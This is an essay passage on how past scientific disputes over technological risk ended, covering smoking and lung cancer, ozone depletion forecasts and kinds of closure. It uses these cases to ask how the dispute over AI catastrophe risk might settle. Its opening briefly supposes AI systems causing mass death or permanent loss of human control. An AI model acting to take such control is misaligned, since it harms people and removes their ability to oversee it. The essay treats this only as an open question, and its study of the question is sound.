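# How scientific disputes over technological risk ended, and what they suggest about AI risk

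## What does it mean to settle a dispute over a technological risk?

Disputes over technological risk are arguments about whether a product, a machine or a line of research will cause serious harm. They usually begin among scientists, and many spread to newspapers, courts and parliaments. Some ended with nearly every specialist agreeing. Others have run for forty years or more, and a few stopped getting attention before anyone had answered the original question.

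Some researchers think AI systems more capable than people could cause an AI catastrophe, meaning a disaster on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Others think this is very unlikely. If time and evidence reliably lead the sides in such disputes to agree before the harm could arrive, governments can wait for an answer. Otherwise, they will have to choose what to do while experts still disagree.

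Six earlier disputes give some idea of how differently these arguments can go.

| Dispute | Feared harm | When the warning was first made | Do specialists now agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Lung cancer in smokers | 1920s and 1930s, with large studies from 1950 | Yes, smoking causes it |
| Ozone depletion | A thinner ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light and more skin cancer | 1971 for supersonic aircraft, 1974 for the gases in spray cans and refrigerators | Yes, the gases destroy ozone |
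| Climate sensitivity (the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air) | Warming large enough to do great damage | 1950s, though the first estimate dates from 1896 | On the warming, yes; on its size, only to within a range |
| Nuclear winter | Smoke from burning cities dims the sun and ruins harvests worldwide | 1982 | No |
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Organisms made in the laboratory escape and spread disease | Early 1970s | Yes, ordinary experiments are safe |
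| Particle colliders | A collision creates a black hole or other object that destroys the Earth | 1999 | Yes, there is no danger |

### Specialists, the public and policy

The last column of the table concerns only specialists. A dispute is scientifically settled when nearly all of them accept an answer, whatever the public or governments do. Public controversy can continue after that, as can the policy debate over what to permit, restrict or ban, though the policy debate sometimes ends before the scientific dispute does.

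The dispute over the supersonic transport, a fast passenger aircraft that the United States planned in the 1960s, shows that parts of a dispute can be settled separately. *Science and Trans-Science*, a 1972 paper by the physicist Alvin Weinberg, sorted the questions the aircraft had raised. Experts agreed that more sunlight means more skin cancer. They had less direct evidence on whether nitric oxide from the engines would thin the ozone layer, and they disagreed about it. Whether to build the aircraft depended on its cost and on what else the country might do with the money, and Weinberg left that decision to politics. Congress had stopped the funding in 1971, well before chemists agreed about the ozone.

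Policy can also change repeatedly while the science does not. *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú, 2005) traces the dispute over saccharin, the first synthetic sweetener, from its discovery in 1878 to 2000. European governments that wanted to protect their sugar revenues banned it, allowed it during both world wars, when sugar ran short, and banned it again between the wars. Toxicology was then too weak a discipline to settle the dispute, and policy changed with the supply of sugar. In the United States, the official toxicologist Harvey Wiley opposed saccharin, but President Theodore Roosevelt, whose doctor gave it to him every day, overruled Wiley.

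The opposite mismatch occurs when specialists largely agree but the public dispute continues. Scholars of rhetoric call some of these disputes "manufactured". *Controversy over uncertainty* (2010) explains that the term covers cases in which interest groups invent a scientific dispute for a public audience, often to delay regulation, and internal documents later reveal the motive. Not every long public dispute starts this way. The US National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) names conflicts of values and interests as a central feature of public controversies over science, and people can have such conflicts honestly. It adds that organised interests are heard more than others, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out what the evidence is.

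The parts of a dispute also affect one another. A government can justify its decision by consulting experts, but its opponents can find experts too, so policy questions tend to turn into scientific disputes. *Controversies and the authority of science* (1987) describes this pattern even in disputes that began as moral or political ones, such as the one over abortion law. A dispute that has gone quiet among specialists may start again if a new law gives someone a reason to re-examine the data.

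### Kinds of closure

Closure is the end of a dispute, however it comes about. Much of the vocabulary for it comes from Engelhardt and Caplan's collection *Scientific Controversies* (1987), which grew out of a project that ran from 1978 to 1982. Its case studies were the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, the classification of homosexuality as a disease, workplace safety standards, and nuclear power. The editors argue in the *Preface* (1987) that ethical and political interests shape such disputes, and that something besides the pursuit of knowledge shaped even the dispute over continental drift.

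In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp points out that the word "closure", as ordinarily used, blurs the difference between resolving a controversy and ending it without resolving it or reaching the truth. He treats closure as an outcome and asks what processes lead to it. He distinguishes five senses of the word, and Vallverdú gives their names and definitions.

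In *sound argument closure*, evidence and reasoning settle the dispute. In *consensus closure*, the participants accept that the results are good enough to stop arguing, although nobody has produced a decisive argument. In *procedural closure*, they complete steps set in advance for ending the dispute, whether or not everyone accepts the result. A dispute dies a *natural death* when researchers leave it unresolved and move on to newer problems. In *negotiation closure*, the parties strike a bargain that suits their scientific and social expectations. Beauchamp stipulated this last sense rather than taking it from ordinary English, and he based his own policy for closing moral disputes on it.

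Other writers define these terms differently. Ernan McMullin, in the same collection, reserved "resolution" for endings that come from evidence and argument, "closure" for those that come from outside science, such as a new law, and "abandonment" for the rest. Allan Mazur, an early student of technical controversies, held that a public scientific controversy closes once a political position has prevailed, whether or not the scientists have resolved their part of it. The broad sense of closure is more convenient for comparing cases because it does not prejudge how any of them ended. But under that definition, a dispute can reach closure while the experts still disagree as much as ever, or after they have agreed on something false.

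Vallverdú objects mainly that these schemes assume one dispute with one ending. Researchers, official assessors, politicians and citizens may each be having their own argument, and a dispute that involves all of them has no single closure. He also adds a kind of closure that the others had missed, in which one agency adopts another's finding without checking it. In 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration banned the sweetener cyclamate after an experiment on rats. Within 72 hours the authorities in Sweden and Finland were preparing to do the same, without running their own tests. But the rats had eaten a mixture of ten parts cyclamate to one part saccharin. Soft drinks containing cyclamate, meanwhile, remained on sale in Spain.

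What counts as an ending also depends on what people feared. Leading American biologists of the early and mid-1970s worried most that recombinant DNA research would accidentally produce disease-causing organisms that would then escape. Leading Soviet biologists had other main concerns, according to *How history and politics affect closure in biomedical discussions*, a chapter that applies Beauchamp's types to the Soviet Union. Proof that the organisms could not survive outside a laboratory would have addressed the Americans' main worry but might not have addressed the Soviet concerns.

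### Questions that science cannot answer

Sound argument closure is impossible for some questions and too expensive for others. Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term *trans-science* for questions of fact that can be "asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science".

Weinberg's leading example was radiation at low doses. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, slightly less than the yearly exposure that American standards accepted at the time, would raise the rate by half of one per cent. Detecting a rise that small would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, and 195 million at 60 per cent. An experimenter could use some 10 million mice by raising the dose to five rems, roughly what a woman might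 receive over her child-bearing years, but only by ignoring the difference between a dose received at once and one spread over decades. The result would also still have to be extrapolated from mice to people. Indirect experiments suggested that the effect falls off faster than the dose, which would make it even smaller, but Weinberg did not consider them conclusive. He also observed that no finite experiment can prove that something is totally harmless.

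The chance of a very improbable accident is similarly hard to settle. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by combining the known failure rates of the parts, and may arrive at one in ten million per reactor per year. But nobody can show that they have counted every way a reactor could fail, and checking the estimate directly would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Experts agree that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless another safeguard prevented it, but they disagree about whether all the rods could ever fail together.

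In these examples the obstacle is expense. Weinberg also used the word "trans-scientific" for two kinds of question that more money would not answer. One kind asks what a particular person will do, as President Kennedy had to when he guessed at Khrushchev's next move in the Cuban missile crisis. People vary too much for social science to predict this. The other kind, such as which scientific field deserves support, is about what is valuable rather than what is true. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The objection is a good one, because waiting for more evidence can help only with the second group. For example, the effect of aircraft exhaust on ozone looked partly trans-scientific in 1972, but measurements later settled the question.

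Engineers made the radiation question less important without answering it. By 1972 they could build reactors that released a hundredth or less of what the original rules allowed, and regulators were lowering the limits to match, which left little to argue about. Weinberg still wished that the scientists had been franker, because neither side in the quarrel between two prominent critics, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, and most nuclear scientists was willing to say that science could not answer the question. He thought that the one job only scientists could do in such a debate was to tell the public where science ends.

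### When evidence brings people together

Evidence can bring two people together only if their hypotheses predict different observations. Suppose that one hypothesis is that a technology is dangerous and its rival is that the technology is safe. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more probable that observation is if the first hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is then a single multiplication:

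odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a technology is dangerous (odds of 9 to 1), and a doubter puts the chance at 1% (odds of 1 to 99). Both then observe something that is 100 times more probable if the technology is dangerous than if it is safe. The first expert's odds rise to 900 to 1, or about 99.9%, and the doubter's rise to 100 to 99, or about 50%. A second, independent observation of the same strength raises the doubter's odds to 10,000 to 99, or about 99%, which ends the disagreement for most purposes. If the observation were equally probable either way, its likelihood ratio would be 1, and the two would stay at 90% and 1% however often they saw it.

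The same arithmetic applies to evidence of safety. Two independent observations, each 100 times more probable if the technology is safe than if it is dangerous, would lower the first expert's probability of danger from 90% to about 8% and then to about 0.1%.

Strong evidence can widen a disagreement between experts before closing it. If one expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a risk is real and another thinks the chance is 0.01%, they are only about ten percentage points apart. An observation that is 100 times more likely if the risk is real moves them to about 92% and 1%. They would seem to have polarised, even though both moved in the same direction and reasoned correctly. More evidence is needed to bring the second expert's estimate close to the first's.

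Weinberg's reactors are an example of a ratio close to 1. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a catastrophic accident at one in ten million per reactor per year, and another puts it at one in 100,000. A thousand reactors then run for ten years without such an accident. The first engineer's estimate gave that outcome a probability of 99.9%, and the second's gave it about 90%, so the clean record favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.1. Ten years without an accident does little to settle their hundredfold disagreement, because both engineers expected that outcome.

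Real experts often disagree about the ratio as well. One may take a result as strong evidence of harm, while another suspects that a flaw in the method would have produced it even if there were no harm, which puts the second expert's ratio near 1. Repeating the study by the same method will not help much, because the repeat would share the flaw. A separate line of evidence, meaning data or reasoning whose errors are largely independent of those in the first, might help. Agreement needs the same scrutiny, because it can rest on a single line of evidence. If Sweden and Finland had banned cyclamate because of the American experiment, three governments would have agreed on the basis of one study in rats.

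## How was it settled that smoking causes lung cancer?

Lung cancer killed 612 people in England and Wales in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals, which suggested that much of the increase was real and not, as some doctors thought, mostly the result of better diagnosis. The main suspected causes were cigarettes and polluted air, including car exhaust and dust from newly tarred roads. Exposure to all of these had risen along with the deaths, so researchers could not identify the cause from trends alone and began comparing individuals. In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller, a doctor in Cologne, found only 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer, compared with 14 among 86 healthy men of similar ages.

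### Comparing hospital patients

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. Richard Doll was a physician and Austin Bradford Hill a statistician, and both smoked. According to Thun, in *When truth is unwelcome*, they expected road tar and exhaust fumes to be mostly to blame. Between April 1948 and October 1949, their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals. For each one, they also questioned a cancer-free patient of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital. Epidemiologists call this a *case-control study*.

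Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only 2 had never smoked regularly, against 27 of the 649 men without cancer. That is about 324 smokers to every non-smoker in the first group and 23 in the second. Dividing 324 by 23 gives 14, which for a rare disease is close to the *relative risk*, or how many times more likely a smoker is to get the disease than a non-smoker. Statisticians had not yet worked out this method in 1950. Thun gives the relative risk as 14 for the British study and nearly 7 for an American one published the same year by Ernst Wynder, then a medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham. Among the London men who smoked, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, against 13.5% of those without cancer.

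The interviewers in Doll and Hill's study nearly always knew which patients had cancer, and they might have pressed those patients harder about their smoking. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had also questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If harder questioning had inflated the answers, these patients should also have reported heavy smoking. Only 8% of them smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 25% of the true lung cancer patients and 10% of the other patients. Patients with other chest diseases also reported ordinary smoking habits, so lung disease did not seem to make people overstate their smoking. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer.

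### Following healthy people

Case-control studies still rely on the memories of people who are already ill. In a *cohort study*, researchers record the habits of healthy people and then track who dies. Doll and Hill wrote to 59,600 British doctors in October 1951, and 41,024 replied. *The British Doctors’ Study (1951–2001)* explains that Doll and Hill chose doctors because they could easily trace them through the medical register and expected them to describe their smoking accurately.

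The first results came out in 1954. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959), a review by the US Surgeon General, gives the figures for the first four and a half years, in which 84 of the men aged 35 or over died of lung cancer. The yearly death rate from the disease per 100,000 men was 7 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers, about 24 times the non-smokers' rate.

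In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society had 22,000 volunteers recruit about 188,000 men aged 50 to 69 in early 1952. The volunteers reported which men had died, and Hammond and Horn obtained the death certificates. After only 20 months, they had recorded enough deaths to publish. Mendes recounts in *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement* that their August 1954 paper concluded that the link between cigarettes and lung cancer was causal. Both men had been heavy cigarette smokers but had switched to pipes by that summer.

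After 44 months, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 12.8 per 100,000 among men who had never smoked and 127.2 among men who smoked only cigarettes, a ratio of ten to one. Among men who smoked two or more packs a day, the ratio was 64 to one, counting only the deaths with the best-established diagnoses. That figure is imprecise because it rests on four deaths among men who had never smoked. The study also made it hard to blame polluted air for the whole difference. City dwellers got more lung cancer, but even in the countryside, smokers died of it far more often than non-smokers.

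### The experiment nobody could run

The best-known sceptic was Ronald Fisher, who had developed much of the theory of randomised experiments. His *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) explains why he thought more studies of this type would not settle the matter. If smoking and cancer occur together, smoking may cause cancer, early cancer may make people smoke, or something else may cause both. An experimenter who rolls dice to decide who smokes can rule out the last two explanations, because neither early cancer nor anything that causes cancer can then affect who smokes.

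Such an experiment would have meant forbidding a thousand teenagers ever to smoke and forcing another thousand to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. Fisher accepted that nobody could do this, and he did not blame the researchers. The experiment would also have been far too small and slow, because at the rate among the British doctors, fewer than two in every thousand middle-aged heavy smokers would die of lung cancer each year.

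Fisher had read that nineteen investigations in different countries confirmed Hill's result. He thought they merely repeated one kind of observation, so they might all share the same flaw. He considered it perfectly rational to give up smoking as insurance against a danger one could not assess. But he opposed using public money to frighten perhaps a hundred million smokers before anyone had ruled out the other explanations.

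### Fisher's gene

Fisher's preferred alternative was a *confounder*, a third factor that produces an association between two things when neither causes the other. He proposed that some people's genes inclined them both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. This was reasonable, because inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer and in which types, and because people choose whether to smoke, so smokers could differ genetically from nonsmokers.

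Fisher had good evidence that genes influence smoking, but no data showing that the same genes cause lung cancer. *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) reports that among German male twins, only 24% of identical pairs differed clearly in their smoking habits, compared with about half of fraternal pairs. When a critic suggested that identical twins copy each other, Fisher obtained records of twins who had grown up apart. Of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, 23 had similar smoking habits, almost the same proportion as among pairs raised together.

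Fisher's sharpest point came from Doll and Hill's own study. If smoke causes cancer in the lung, people who inhale it should be at greater risk. Yet 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, against 67.2% of the smokers in the comparison group. Fisher noted that heavy smokers were more likely to inhale than light smokers, so the cancer patients should have included a larger share of inhalers even if inhaling had no effect. He asked for the original counts and compared men who smoked similar amounts. If inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the men with cancer should have been inhalers, but only 399 were. He wrote mockingly that, by Doll and Hill's reasoning, inhaling must prevent cancer.

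Doll and Hill had reported the anomaly in 1950, but found that it disappeared when they compared the cancer patients with all the other patients interviewed, allowing for age and sex. They suggested waiting until the size of the smoke particles carrying the carcinogen was known. But even finding no difference in inhaling was awkward for them, and Fisher could fairly complain that they had not asked the 40,000 doctors about it. They did ask women doctors in a later study, and inhaling was more common among those who developed lung cancer.

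Fisher also pointed out that lung cancer was rising faster in men than in women, although women's smoking had increased much more. The most likely explanation is the delay between starting to smoke and developing the disease. Doll and Hill thought this might be 20 to 50 years, and American women took up smoking in large numbers about two decades after men. Women's lung cancer death rate peaked in 2002, twelve years after men's. Fisher conceded that the gene he proposed could not explain the rise in lung cancer over time. A population's genes do not change enough in 25 years to multiply deaths fifteenfold, so he needed another cause for the increase.

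### Berkson's objection

Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Foundation, doubted that the people in the cohort studies were typical. About 31% of the male British doctors had not sent usable replies, and Hammond and Horn's volunteers had not picked their men at random. Berkson also found it suspicious that smokers in these studies had higher death rates from many diseases, not just lung cancer. He thought it more likely that the samples were biased, or that non-smokers were cautious people with stronger constitutions, than that tobacco caused so many illnesses.

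Selection could make smoking look dangerous even if it were harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 people, smokers or not, are already dying. If 80 of the dying smokers join the study but only 20 of the dying non-smokers do, the smokers will have four times as many deaths early in the study. Once those people have died, however, the two groups will have the same death rate. If Berkson was right, the difference between smokers and non-smokers should have faded as the study went on. Instead it grew, as Zwahlen (2009) recounts in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*.

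The pattern of deaths also did not fit the idea that smokers were generally weaker. Hammond and Horn counted 7,316 deaths among regular cigarette smokers, compared with the 4,651 expected at non-smokers' death rates. Smokers' overall death rate was therefore about 1.6 times as high as non-smokers', but their death rate from lung cancer was ten times as high. A weak constitution might explain the higher overall rate, but not easily such a large difference in lung cancer. Berkson was right, though, that the link extended beyond lung cancer, since over half of the extra deaths came from coronary disease. Researchers later concluded that smoking does cause many diseases.

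### How common would the hidden factor have to be?

The statistician Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors gave the best reply to Fisher's genetic hypothesis in 1959. Their paper, *Smoking and lung cancer*, used a few lines of algebra to show how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole association.

Suppose that smoking does nothing and that a gene causes the entire difference. People without the gene get lung cancer at a rate *r*, and people with it at a higher rate, *r + d*. The gene is present in a share *s* of smokers and a smaller share *n* of non-smokers. Then:

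smokers' rate = *r + sd*

non-smokers' rate = *r + nd*

relative risk = (*r + sd*) / (*r + nd*)

Adding the same amount *r* to the top and bottom of the fraction moves it closer to 1. The relative risk is therefore at most *s/n*, which it reaches when *r* is zero, meaning that nobody without the gene gets the disease. So if smokers have nine times the risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

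This requirement is very hard to meet. If 10% of non-smokers have the gene, at least 90% of smokers must have it. If 12% of non-smokers have it, the explanation fails, because 108% of smokers would need it. These figures also assume the case most favourable to the genetic explanation. If the gene instead multiplies a person's risk by 20 and is present in 10% of non-smokers and 50% of smokers, then, taking the risk without the gene as 1, the average risk is 2.9 for non-smokers and 10.5 for smokers, a ratio of only 3.6. Even if every smoker had the gene, the ratio would be 6.9.

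A genetic explanation is even harder to defend for heavy smokers, whose relative risk of lung cancer Zwahlen puts at about 60 in the data that Cornfield and colleagues used. A gene that explained this could be present in at most one non-smoker in 60, and it would have to be steadily more common among people who smoked more. It would also have to raise the risk of lung cancer at least as much as smoking appeared to, and nobody had suggested a candidate.

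None of this rules out such a gene. Zwahlen, who reads the 1959 paper as an informal use of likelihood ratios, says that the paper could not refute every objection. It showed that the observations were far more probable if smoking caused cancer than if any proposed alternative were true.

Evidence from people who stopped smoking also counted against Fisher's theory. Former smokers had lower death rates from lung cancer than those who continued, but Fisher replied that people able to give up might have different genes from people who could not. That reply cannot explain a fall in lung cancer across a whole group, because giving up smoking does not change the group's genes. Many British doctors gave up during the study, and *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll and Peto, 1976) found that lung cancer became relatively less common among the doctors as a group, while other cancers did not.

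In 2008 several teams of geneticists found something like what Fisher had imagined. They linked variants in a group of nicotine-receptor genes on chromosome 15 to both heavier smoking and lung cancer. But each copy of the main variant raises the risk of lung cancer by only about 30%. By Cornfield's reasoning, an effect that small could not produce a ninefold difference in risk between smokers and nonsmokers, however unevenly the variant was distributed between them.

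### Animals, tissue and smoke

Fisher wanted a different kind of evidence, and by the late 1950s laboratories were supplying it. In 1931 the Argentine researcher Angel Roffo had produced tumours by smearing tobacco condensate on rabbits, but critics objected that he had burned the tobacco at the wrong temperature. Wynder, Graham and their colleague Adele Croninger answered that objection in 1953 by collecting tar from a machine that smoked cigarettes roughly as a person does. They painted the tar on the backs of mice, for 71 weeks on average, and about half of the animals developed tumours, including confirmed cancers. Because the experimenters decided which mice got the tar, a genetic inclination to smoke could not explain the result. The experiment showed that cigarette smoke contained something capable of causing cancer.

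Results on skin may not apply to lungs, however, and attempts to give animals lung cancer by making them breathe smoke had failed. The British researcher R. D. Passey exposed mice, rats and hamsters to strong concentrations of smoke for five years without producing a lung tumour, which he called "a striking negative result". Burney judged the animal experiments as a whole inconclusive. Sceptics were right to mention the failures, but it was unclear whether the failures meant that smoke was harmless to lungs or that rodents were poor models for people who smoke for decades.

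Studies of human tissue filled part of that gap. Oscar Auerbach and his colleagues examined about 25,000 sections of airway from 117 autopsies. The 16 non-smokers had the fewest abnormal cells, followed by people who had smoked less than a pack a day, then heavier smokers, then smokers who had died of lung cancer. Precancerous changes also appeared in smokers who had died of other causes, so the link could not come merely from doctors writing "lung cancer" more readily on smokers' death certificates. But a gene could still have caused both the smoking and the abnormal cells.

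Chemists answered a simpler objection, that tobacco smoke contained no plausible cancer-causing agent. In 1950 the only cancer-causing substance Doll and Hill could name in the smoke was arsenic, and the evidence that arsenic caused lung cancer was weak. During the 1950s chemists confirmed that the smoke contained benzpyrene, which is also found in soot, long known to cause cancer in chimney sweeps. They had not shown how much lung cancer benzpyrene caused, and Burney thought other substances were probably involved.

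Each line of evidence had a different weakness. Biased recruitment might have distorted the death rates in a cohort study of doctors, and a substance that causes tumours in mice might not cause them in people. Neither weakness could explain the other result, so anyone who still doubted that smoking causes lung cancer needed a separate explanation for each result.

### The companies' campaign

The mouse experiment frightened the industry more than the statistics had. *Life* magazine gave it several pages, and tobacco shares fell sharply. On 14 December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies, apart from Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. Proctor describes in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* how the companies then bought advertisements, issued press releases and reports, and courted science journalists. They also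 paid for research and called for more of it, to present the question as open.

Their spokesman on the science was Clarence Little, scientific director of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. He argued that the failed inhalation experiments counted against a simple causal explanation. He also complained that Hammond and Horn had ignored factors such as personality and previous infections, according to *Diagnosis* (2022), which reproduces an interview from the period. Serious scientists were raising some of the same objections.

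Researchers inside the companies, however, had less doubt than the advertisements suggested. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at RJ Reynolds, told his managers in a confidential survey that animal experiments seemed to show carcinogens in tobacco. That year the American Tobacco Company paid for secret animal tests to find out whether the tobacco or the cigarette paper was causing cancer, and learned it was the tobacco. By 1961 the research director of Philip Morris was writing privately that practically every class of compound in cigarette smoke included carcinogens, but none of the companies publicly admitted such findings.

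Cigarette sales recovered after 1953 and kept growing for decades, which Proctor takes as a sign that the campaign worked. The industry sometimes measured its own success. In its test of a 1972 film, the share of viewers who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer dropped from 74.9% before to 57.1% after. Public doubt also had other causes. In 1960 only a third of American doctors told a survey that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, and nearly half of them smoked. Thun thinks doctors' own smoking made them slow to accept the evidence.

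### When specialists agreed

The researchers closest to the evidence were convinced earlier. In 1957 a study group set up by four American health organisations, including the National Cancer Institute, concluded "beyond reasonable doubt" that smoking was a cause of the most common type of lung cancer. Britain's Medical Research Council concluded the same year that the most reasonable interpretation of the evidence was direct cause and effect. In 1959 Burney called smoking the principal cause of the increase in lung cancer. Proctor considers the scientific question settled by the end of the 1950s, and IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, also says the link was reliably established in that decade.

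The question was settled less than ten years after the large studies of 1950, which is quick for a disease that takes decades to appear. This was possible because millions of people had already been smoking for decades. Smokers had been dying of lung cancer long before anyone counted the deaths properly, and by 1956 the disease was killing more than 29,000 Americans a year.

The Surgeon General's report of January 1964, *Smoking and Health*, therefore confirmed a view that most specialists already held. An expert committee reviewed the evidence, including seven large cohort studies covering 1,123,000 men. It concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and probably does so in women, for whom there was less evidence. It also called smoking a health hazard serious enough to "warrant appropriate remedial action". The committee admitted that most of the available comparisons gave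 little information about whether smokers differed from other people in constitution or personality, but it did not think this put the main conclusion in doubt. Berkson still disagreed after the report came out.

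## Why did forecasts of ozone loss shrink before the ozone hole was found?

When chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, any damage was still too small to measure, whereas smokers were already dying in large numbers when Doll and Hill began to study them. The chemists were forecasting from laboratory chemistry, and for the next ten years specialists argued mainly about how large the eventual loss would be.

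Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 km up, where it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that damages living things.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers liked them because they do not burn and react with almost nothing. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported that the air still contained nearly all of the two main CFCs ever produced. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* recounts that they thought this "constitutes no conceivable hazard".

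Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases would end up. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere. There they meet strong ultraviolet light, which breaks chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom (Cl) can then take part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

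In the first reaction, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and loses its own, so the chlorine can react with ozone again. The free oxygen atom usually comes from another ozone molecule that sunlight has split, so each round removes two ozone molecules.

Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, because it drives the reaction without being used up. The atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone explained in an appendix to a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that this lets a scarce gas control the amount of a much more abundant one (Cicerone, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*). If each chlorine atom goes through 10,000 rounds of the reaction, a gas present at one part per billion can control another present at ten parts per million, which is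 about as concentrated as ozone gets.

The chain stops when the chlorine enters a more stable compound. Chlorine atoms react with methane to form hydrogen chloride, and chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Neither compound attacks ozone, but hydroxyl (OH), a very reactive fragment of water, can release the chlorine from hydrogen chloride. A few reaction rates largely determine how much of the chlorine is active at any time, and therefore how much ozone is lost.

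A natural event had already provided some evidence that catalysts destroy ozone. In August 1972 a burst of protons from the sun struck the upper atmosphere near the poles and produced nitric oxide, which destroys ozone in a similar two-step cycle. A satellite recorded a fall in ozone that lasted several weeks. According to Cicerone, later calculations matched the measured losses very well up to a height of 50 km. This match supported the general theory, though the catalyst was not chlorine.

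### Ten years of changing estimates

The National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at about their current rate. The loss would take a century or more to reach that level, when the amount of CFCs in the air would stop rising. The table compares these estimates with those of a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which recalculated the loss about once a year using the latest chemistry. The group always assumed emissions at the 1974 rate, so changes in industry's emissions did not affect its results.

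| Academy report | Academy's estimate of eventual loss | Livermore calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, within a range of 2–20% | 14% in 1975, 7% in 1977 |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 19% in 1979 |
| 1982 | About 6% | 5% in 1981 |
| 1984 | 2–4% | 4% in 1984 |

The 1976 figures come from *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, an article in Resources, and the 1979 figure comes from *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980). The 1982 figure is Cicerone's. The 1984 figure and the Livermore results appear in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in the World Meteorological Organization's 1985 ozone assessment.

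The estimates shrank unevenly. They fell in 1976, when chemists added chlorine nitrate to their models, which made more of the modelled chlorine inactive. They rose sharply after a new measurement showed that nitric oxide reacts with the hydrogen compound HO₂ much faster than chemists had assumed. That reaction produces hydroxyl, so the models now contained more hydroxyl and more active chlorine. The Academy's 1979 panel started from a modelled loss of 18.6%. It lowered this to 16.5% to allow for other effects, such as the possible destruction of some CFCs before they reached the stratosphere, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980).

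After 1979, new measurements began to lower the forecasts of ozone loss. Laboratories found that hydroxyl reacts faster than expected with nitric acid, peroxynitric acid, hydrogen peroxide and HO₂, and all four reactions remove hydroxyl. They also found that sunlight breaks up peroxynitric acid more slowly than they had thought, which leaves more of it to react with hydroxyl.

These modest changes had large effects. In *Recent Developments in Stratospheric Photochemistry*, another appendix to the 1982 report, Wofsy and Logan calculated that the new rates cut hydroxyl at 20 km to about a third of its earlier value. The amount of chlorine monoxide varies with the square of the amount of hydroxyl, because hydroxyl raises it in two ways. Hydroxyl releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride, and it also ties up nitrogen oxides as nitric acid, which leaves less nitric oxide to turn chlorine monoxide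 back into chlorine. Cutting hydroxyl to a third therefore cuts chlorine monoxide to about a ninth.

The revised models also agreed better with the atmosphere. The 1979 models had predicted more than ten times as much chlorine monoxide below 25 km as balloon instruments found, and between a fifth and a half of the observed nitrogen oxides. The new rates removed most of both errors. This gave chemists a good reason to prefer the lower forecasts, although Wofsy and Logan compared the models with measurements for 30° north and had no measurements of hydroxyl below 30 km. They thought the slow reactions they had studied might hold "further chemical surprises".

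The forecasts were also volatile because the total loss was a small difference between two large changes. Chlorine would destroy much of the ozone near 40 km, but the thinner ozone there would let through more ultraviolet light, which would produce extra ozone lower down. *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) described a scenario in which a 30% loss high up and a 10% gain below left a total loss of 2%. A moderate error in either change could double the total loss or turn it into a gain. Models that also included rising methane and carbon dioxide, which slow the destruction of ozone, sometimes predicted no loss.

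Scientists could not yet check any of these forecasts against measurements of ozone. In November 1979 experts advising UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, noted that the models implied ozone had already fallen by about 2%, too little for the instruments of the time to detect. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* calculates that today's satellites could have detected ozone loss caused by humans by the late 1950s, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, where ozone naturally varies little. The main cause then was carbon tetrachloride, a solvent.

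### The discovery in Antarctica

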